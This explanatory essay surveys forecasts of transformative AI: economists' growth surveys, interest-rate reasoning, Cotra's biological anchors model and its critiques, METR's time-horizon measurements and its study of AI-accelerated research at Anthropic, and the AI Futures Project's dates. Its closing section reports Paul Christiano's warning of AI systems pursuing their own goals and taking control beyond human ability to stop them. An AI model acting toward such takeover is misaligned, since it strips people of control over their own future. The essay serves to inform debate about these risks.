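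A forty-year delay in adoption, starting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would end in 2062, well within the fifty years covered by the longtermist claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of an upheaval by 2030. It rules out a transformation by 2076 only if the necessary AI systems are themselves still decades away.

### What economists expect

The most detailed survey of economists is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by a team led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The team questioned 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

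*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median member of every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economists' forecast was this modest even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

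The team also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the forecasts for 2050, which are growth of 3.5% a year, about ten million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth holding 80% of wealth. After fifty years of 3.5% growth, output would be about twice what it would be at 2%. In *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement on Investing), Klement notes that only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% in this scenario, and suspects that they were partly promoting their own business.

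These forecasts, and the LEAP panel's higher median of 5% in a similar scenario, are hard to reconcile with the growth models unless respondents expected severe bottlenecks or slow adoption. Economists know a great deal about how past technologies spread and have good reason to distrust predictions of a break in a 150-year trend. But that experience may also lead them to treat machines that can replace people as just another technology like the computer.

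Other recent surveys asked vaguer questions. In an October 2026 *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to bring significantly higher growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, according to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected meaningful productivity gains within a year. Neither poll is evidence of a transformation, because "significantly" and "meaningful" could describe a gain of half a percentage point.

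### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour may be more informative than survey answers. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. The real rate should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

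A standard formula for the real interest rate is:

*r = ρ + θg*

Here *ρ* is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and *g* is 2%, the real rate is 3%.

Now take a bond that pays out in thirty years. Suppose that growth will stay at 2% for twenty years, and that investors think it may then jump to 30% for the last ten. The same assumptions give these yields:

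| Chance of explosive growth in the last ten years | Yearly real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

An even chance raises the yield by only two percentage points, because the bond remains valuable if growth stays normal. The risk of extinction also raises yields. If the probability of extinction within *T* years is *p*, the yield on a bond maturing in *T* years rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds about a third of a percentage point, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points.

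When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online, real interest rates over thirty to fifty years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. For much of 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds yielded about 2.5%, still far below the 11% expected if investors were certain of explosive growth in the 2040s.

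Such a yield is much weaker evidence against the claim that transformative AI "may well happen". Nobody knows *ρ* or *θ* precisely, and small changes in either could hide the effect of a 10% chance. With *ρ* at 0.5% instead of 1%, for example, normal growth alone would produce a yield of 2.5%, and a 10% chance of explosive growth would raise it to 2.8%. The effect is smaller still over fifty years, when even a 50% chance can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the yield.

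Markets may also fail to reflect what well-informed people believe. An investor who expects interest rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. If the bet pays off only when transformative AI arrives, the winnings would be of little use, because by then either everyone would be rich or nobody would be alive. Few investors would risk much on such a bet. The investors who expect explosive growth may also control too little money between them to move the market for government debt.

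The link between growth and interest rates could be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings valuable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might be worth nearly as much to a rich person in 2056 as to a poorer one today. People who expect AI to take their jobs while others collect the profits might also save more, which would push rates down. Nor would a rise in rates necessarily mean that investors expect a transformation, because companies now borrow heavily to build data centres and would push rates up even if they expected AI to be only another profitable technology.

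## Models based on computing power

Models based on computing power estimate when capable AI will arrive, a date that growth theory leaves open. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then when a developer could afford it.

Karnofsky based his dates mainly on the best known of these models. Cotra (2020) presented it as work in progress in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" means transformative AI). In the post releasing the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still changing.

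### The biological anchors method

Cotra's method has four steps:

1. Choose several biological quantities, the "anchors", and use each one to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. Weight the estimates by plausibility and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Project how many operations a developer could buy in each later year, given trends in spending and hardware prices, and how far better algorithms will have reduced the requirement.
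4. For each year, add up the probability of every requirement that a developer could meet by then.

Two of the anchors come from multiplication. For one, Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> operations over 32 years (a billion seconds). She multiplied this total by a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

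The evolution anchor counts the operations in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Most of these operations took place in tiny worms. Cotra assumed 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each performing 10,000 operations a second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which gives a total of 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

For the other anchors she used a formula:

*Training computation = F × H × N*

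Here *F* is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience, *H* is the "effective horizon" in seconds, and *N* is the number of training examples it needs. Cotra set *F* at 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her figure for the brain. Doubling the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, raises *N* by about 74%. A brain-sized network would have roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

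The effective horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse, according to Epoch AI's summary of the method. A single word may be enough for a system that writes grammatical English, while a system that learns new skills over several months might need months. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She therefore used three anchors for the brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons.

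The genome anchor uses a long horizon but only 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted this anchor because it implied that training a system to pick up new video games as well as a person does would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, yet nobody had managed it.

| Anchor | Typical requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% |
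| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds or minutes) | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (hours or days) | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (months or years) | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | unknown | 10% |

The medium-horizon figure is inferred from the short and long ones, since each horizon, from short to medium to long, is about a thousand times longer than the last. The running total of the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, passes 50% at the medium horizon.

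Cotra also adjusted the estimates to reflect that no company had yet built transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. She reasoned that if that had been enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close. She ruled out every requirement below 10<sup>23</sup> operations and assigned less probability to those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

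She put 90% on the anchors taken together because, she argued, machine learning had already proved far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training used less computation than animals performed in one second of evolutionary history. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as an early jellyfish. For the remaining 10%, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

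Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 65% by 2076, almost the same as the LEAP experts' figure, though they were asked about AGI.

### Later versions

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she now thought that training on short horizons might be enough. She had also adopted an easier test for transformative AI, so part of the change comes from forecasting a different event.

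Her new figures rise by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but by only ten over the next decade. They imply that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, there is just a 20% chance that it will arrive in the 2040s. Some slowing is reasonable, because spending cannot grow quickly for ever, but such a sharp slowdown suggests that the figures are rough.

Cotra has continued to find her forecasts too cautious. In a 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she revisited a forecast from about a month earlier. Her median had been that, by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate would take a skilled person 24 hours. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a secondhand summary, gives early 2030 as her date for "AI research parity", when an AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than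 going back to the AI of 2020. That is a narrower event than transformative AI, so the date doesn't replace her 2040 median.

Cotra's original model leaves out an important factor, the useful work that AI systems can do before any of them is transformative. Weaker systems can already help with chip design and AI research, and Davidson added their contribution in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms.

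As AI takes over more tasks in Davidson's simulation, it speeds up research on hardware and software, which makes the next system more capable. If effective compute grew by a constant factor of 3.6 a year, a developer would need about seven years to increase it 10,000-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected the increase to take about three years with this feedback included, and clearly superhuman systems to follow within another year. Because the feedback starts before AI can do everything, it also brought the median date for reaching that point forward by about ten years, to 2043.

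Other models also project the supply of computing power but do not use biology to estimate how much is required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the requirement from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a system's performance and the computation used to train it. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI does not present this forecast as its staff's considered view, because the inputs only extend past trends. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) derives its date from current growth in computation and algorithmic progress, using a simplified version of a model by the forecasting group AI Futures.

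| Forecast | Median | Chance by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | about 65% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 2060 | about 57% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | at least 60% |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | more than 50% |
| Epoch AI's default inputs, 2023 | 2036 | at least 70% |

All five forecasts put the probability by 2076 above one half, but they are far from independent. Karnofsky's figures draw on Cotra's report, Davidson extended Cotra's model, and Epoch AI's model has the same structure as Cotra's on the supply side.

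### The error in effective compute

By 2026 there were enough data to check the models' inputs. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, did this using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, compared with about 3.6-fold in the models.

If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to increase it by *n* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is:

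*years = n / log<sub>10</sub>(g)*

GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is around 10<sup>35</sup>, so the gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, would close it in about 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7 times a year, or 1.029 orders of magnitude, would close it in about 12 years, in 2032.

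Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra's figures implied that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI found that their efficiency was tripling annually. The models' overall growth factor of 3.6 a year, divided by 1.3 for algorithms, implies that physical computation would grow about 2.8 times a year, while the measured growth was 3.6 times. The table shows the effect of correcting each input separately.

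| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to 10<sup>31</sup> (short horizon) | Years to 10<sup>35</sup> (medium horizon) | Years to 10<sup>38</sup> (long horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the models assumed | 3.6 times | 14 | 22 | 27 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7 times | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 8 | 12 | 15 |

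Alexander gives the same figure, 3.6 times a year, for the growth in effective compute assumed in the models and for the measured growth in physical computation, so one of the two may be a mistake. The measured figure looks about right. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year. The assumed figure may be too high, since the original settings of Davidson's model implied growth of only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years, and the models' error would be even larger.

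The calculation also simplifies Cotra's model, whose median was 2052 rather than 2042. She capped efficiency gains. On the short-horizon anchor, for example, the computing requirement halved every three years but could fall only a hundredfold in total, a limit it would reach after about twenty years.

The measured rate also cannot continue for long. Spending on the largest training runs has recently grown about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer that spent $10 billion on a run would be spending nearly $100 trillion ten years later, close to the yearly output of the world economy. Growth must therefore slow well before then. Developers might reach a requirement near 10<sup>35</sup> before that happens, but probably not one of 10<sup>38</sup> or more. In that case, the remaining orders of magnitude would have to come more slowly from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

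Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of the change. The rest came from a lower requirement, based on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Nobody had measured that share directly.

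### Whether the anchors are relevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized Cotra's method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He did not believe that people could use biological quantities to estimate how much computation AI would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a model assuming steady algorithmic progress could not account for.

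One of his examples, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, concerns AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. If algorithms had been halving the computation needed at roughly Cotra's rate, the methods of 2006 should have matched AlphaGo when given 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train networks with many layers, so more computing power would not have produced a strong Go program. The example shows that a new method can improve on earlier ones by far more than the assumed trend predicts. Effective compute could still be a meaningful measure, because a much higher rate of algorithmic progress would also fit the example.

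Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find something sooner, so AI would arrive earlier than Cotra predicted. His argument didn't depend on any particular breakthrough. Alexander accepts this reasoning but thinks progress has so far come from the existing approach, with no change as fundamental as Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

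The evolution anchor is the easiest to ridicule, since it is hard to see why the number of nematodes should affect when a company can build AI. Alexander replies that the anchors requiring the least and most computing power roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days would hardly change the forecast. This is true of the median, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

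A better defence is that even a large error in the requirement moves the date by a limited amount. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than Cotra thought, the date moves by about five years at growth of 3.6 times a year and by three years at 10.7. This defence weakens once growth slows, because each further factor of ten then takes longer. The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander suggests. The short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, or nearly 13 years at the growth the models assumed.

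He also thinks recent systems have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because they can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the world. But this confuses the length of a task with its effective horizon. Cotra's example was a customer-service call, which lasts several minutes, although a system could learn most of what it needs by predicting one word at a time. Language models get much of their ability from that kind of training. If such a model can then do a day's work, that is evidence for short horizons, which would lower the requirement.

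### A few inputs that matter most

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report's complexity hid a simple assumption. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. On this view, the forecast is mostly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips.

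Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some things, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it turns its assumptions into a date. The comparison is unconvincing because a slowdown in chip progress is far more likely than a meteor. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave several reasons to expect a slowdown, including physical limits and shortages of rare materials. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* found that disagreement over hardware prices accounted for much of the difference between Cotra's dates and those implied by the tournament forecasts. But the tournament's price forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong, and Cotra considered her own price forecasts unreliable for years after 2040.

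Nostalgebraist also made a smaller point, which proved more important, about Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she took the estimate mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of the oldest. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months.

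Cotra then assumed slower progress, because researchers had been competing directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet practise on a transformative task. Keeping the halving every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year, with the models' other inputs would have cut the 22 years to about 18. That rate is still far below Epoch AI's figure. Alexander attributes the remaining difference to the task, because researchers had already found the easy improvements in basic image recognition, while many easy improvements remained at the frontier of AI.

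Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a fault in the model's design. The model uses a wide distribution for the computing requirement but single known values for the halving times of hardware prices and algorithms. An error in a growth rate compounds every year, whereas an error in the requirement shifts the date only once. If growth is anywhere from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take between 11 and 30 years. Allowing for that range would have put much more probability on early dates. Cotra's published forecast gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect it.

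### Did the method fail, or one input?

Alexander finds the report's history encouraging. Cotra correctly expected progress to come from larger training runs and roughly anticipated the growth in spending. He thinks that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

Critics on the discussion forum LessWrong disputed this in February 2026. They argued that a long report with many equations can look rigorous even when nobody understands the quantities that go into it. Averaging several estimates helps if each is roughly sound, they said, but not if the process that produced them is disconnected from the subject. They also argued that much recent progress came from having systems compute for longer before answering, which the model did not measure. This allowed GPT-5 to improve greatly on GPT-4 with perhaps ten times the training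 computation or less, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

Others replied that this source of progress is limited. Longer computation raises the cost of every answer, and beyond a certain point hiring a person is cheaper. Training costs, by contrast, are spread over all the system's users.

The evidence doesn't fully support either side. The corrected model gives a date near current forecasts, but this agreement is a weak test because those forecasts could also be wrong, and many come from people who use similar models. Yudkowsky was right that AI would advance faster than Cotra expected, but he gave few numbers, so it's hard to say how accurate his own approach was. His clearest number was an even-odds bet on 2030, which he didn't make entirely seriously. The effective-compute data show that one input was badly wrong, but they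 can't show that the compute requirement was right, since nobody will know that until someone trains a transformative system.

### Bounds on the date

Karnofsky defends the report differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He rejects an early reader's comparison of Cotra's framework to climate models. Climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's framework leaves out influences on AI that are almost certain to matter. It treats computation as the only serious obstacle and assumes that developers will train one system by brute trial and error on very long tasks. Karnofsky thinks AI will almost certainly not arrive that way. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy first, bringing in money, data and better designs.

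He uses the report to decide which probabilities are defensible. On its projections, developers could afford almost any training run they might plausibly need by 2060, and could afford to repeat all the computation in the history of animal brains by 2100. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered this to 50% because he thinks claims this dramatic carry a burden of proof. He finds estimates between 25% and 75% understandable, but not those outside that range. For 2100, his range is one third to about 90%.

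This argument supports the claim about 2076 better than it would support a precise date. The measured growth rates also strengthen it, because they bring forward the time when computation is plentiful. But plentiful computation ensures transformative AI only if developers can use it to teach a system the necessary skills. They may lack suitable data, or a way for a system to practise a task, such as running a laboratory, millions of times. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the model can represent such obstacles as a higher computing requirement. It can, but the user must then estimate how much higher, and the biological anchors don't help with that estimate.

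Cotra's 10% probability that none of the anchors is enough is therefore an important judgement. She said that a figure closer to 25% would also be defensible. Using 25% and reducing the other weights in proportion would lower her 2020 forecast for 2076 from about 65% to 54%. She could also understand someone who gave only a one in three chance, instead of her 80%, that the long-horizon network or something needing less computation would be enough. That person could put the probability by 2076 well below one half without disputing any of the trends in spending, hardware or algorithms.

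## Measured progress in AI and extrapolation from it

Some forecasters predict AI progress from the computing power that developers use. Others measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend. The second group don't have to guess how much computation a transformative system needs, but they must assume that test scores are a good guide to when AI will change the world.

### How METR measures a time horizon

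Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because new systems soon score close to 100%. Researchers then switch to a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. In 2025 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed a common scale, the time each task takes a person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 small software tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

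The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time.
4. METR reads off the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steep the curve is, the curve has this form:

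*P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>]*

A horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The system itself may need only a few minutes for each.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles, which gives a 90% horizon of about seven minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The 99% figure is far from the middle of the curve and may be badly wrong, but someone who needs near-certain results can clearly delegate only much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

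The 50% horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the system usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. With few harder tasks left, one more success or failure can change the estimate by hours.

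The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision also lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 12 hours, the horizon must double this many times:

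*log<sub>2</sub>(167/12) = 3.8*

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. From that starting point, a horizon of one month is 5.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Time to a month at 50% success, from 12 hours | Time to a month at 80% success, from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 22 months |
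| 196 days | 24 months | 35 months |

The 50% horizon would reach a working month between early 2027 and early 2028, counting from the release of Opus 4.6. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives METR's original projection as late 2028 to early 2031. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date before that range, because the horizon has grown faster than its long-run average.

Whether the fast rate will last depends on what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If these were a one-off improvement, the doubling time could lengthen again as developers use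 up the gains, but it could shorten further if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

METR investigated that second possibility at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of algorithmic progress, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

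METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider because it also accounts for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

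METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current acceleration. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom made important contributions on its own.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than METR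 would like.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

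The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam attributes much of the later acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was 30% higher than the baseline, progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The index also favours tasks with easily verified results, and AI may improve fastest on those.

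METR gave little weight to what Anthropic's employees said about their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a reported fourfold gain was really about 1.6-fold. The effect on overall progress would be smaller still, because AI research also needs computing power.

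Code output is an alternative to self-reports. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

### How the AI Futures Project turns the pace into dates

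The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used them to revise the group's forecasts for two kinds of system:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
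- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

To get these dates, the group first estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Its answer was that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation from METR's figures agrees:

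*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive. If doubling research labour, with computing power unchanged, raises the pace of progress by only 41%, researchers would have to be about 2.9 times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Resulting date |
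|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
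| Simulate many futures and keep those that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The date from Davidson's model assumes that better software can sustain an accelerating loop without more chips. The last method uses the group's full model, which also includes how automation speeds up further progress. The group ran it with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. When the group also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates were later.

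Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several use the same estimate from METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulated futures also have a problem, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's estimate may not be that strong, because METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times.

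Lifland and colleagues suspect that errors in the model's settings or design produced the 4% figure, though they have not reached a firm conclusion about which. If the model was wrong about the present, the few runs that happen to match the present may also be wrong about the future.

Other people drew more moderate conclusions from the same evidence. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, who also expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He thinks the METR findings should not have surprised anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress.

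The condition about slowing down also matters. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 were 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, a 30% chance of a slowdown would make the overall chance 45%.

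### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind most chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave three public lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself. His central claim was that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them.

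Christiano said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a probability of AI takeover, so any number was a subjective opinion. He thought that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, because developers would not take the fastest path, but he still considered the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

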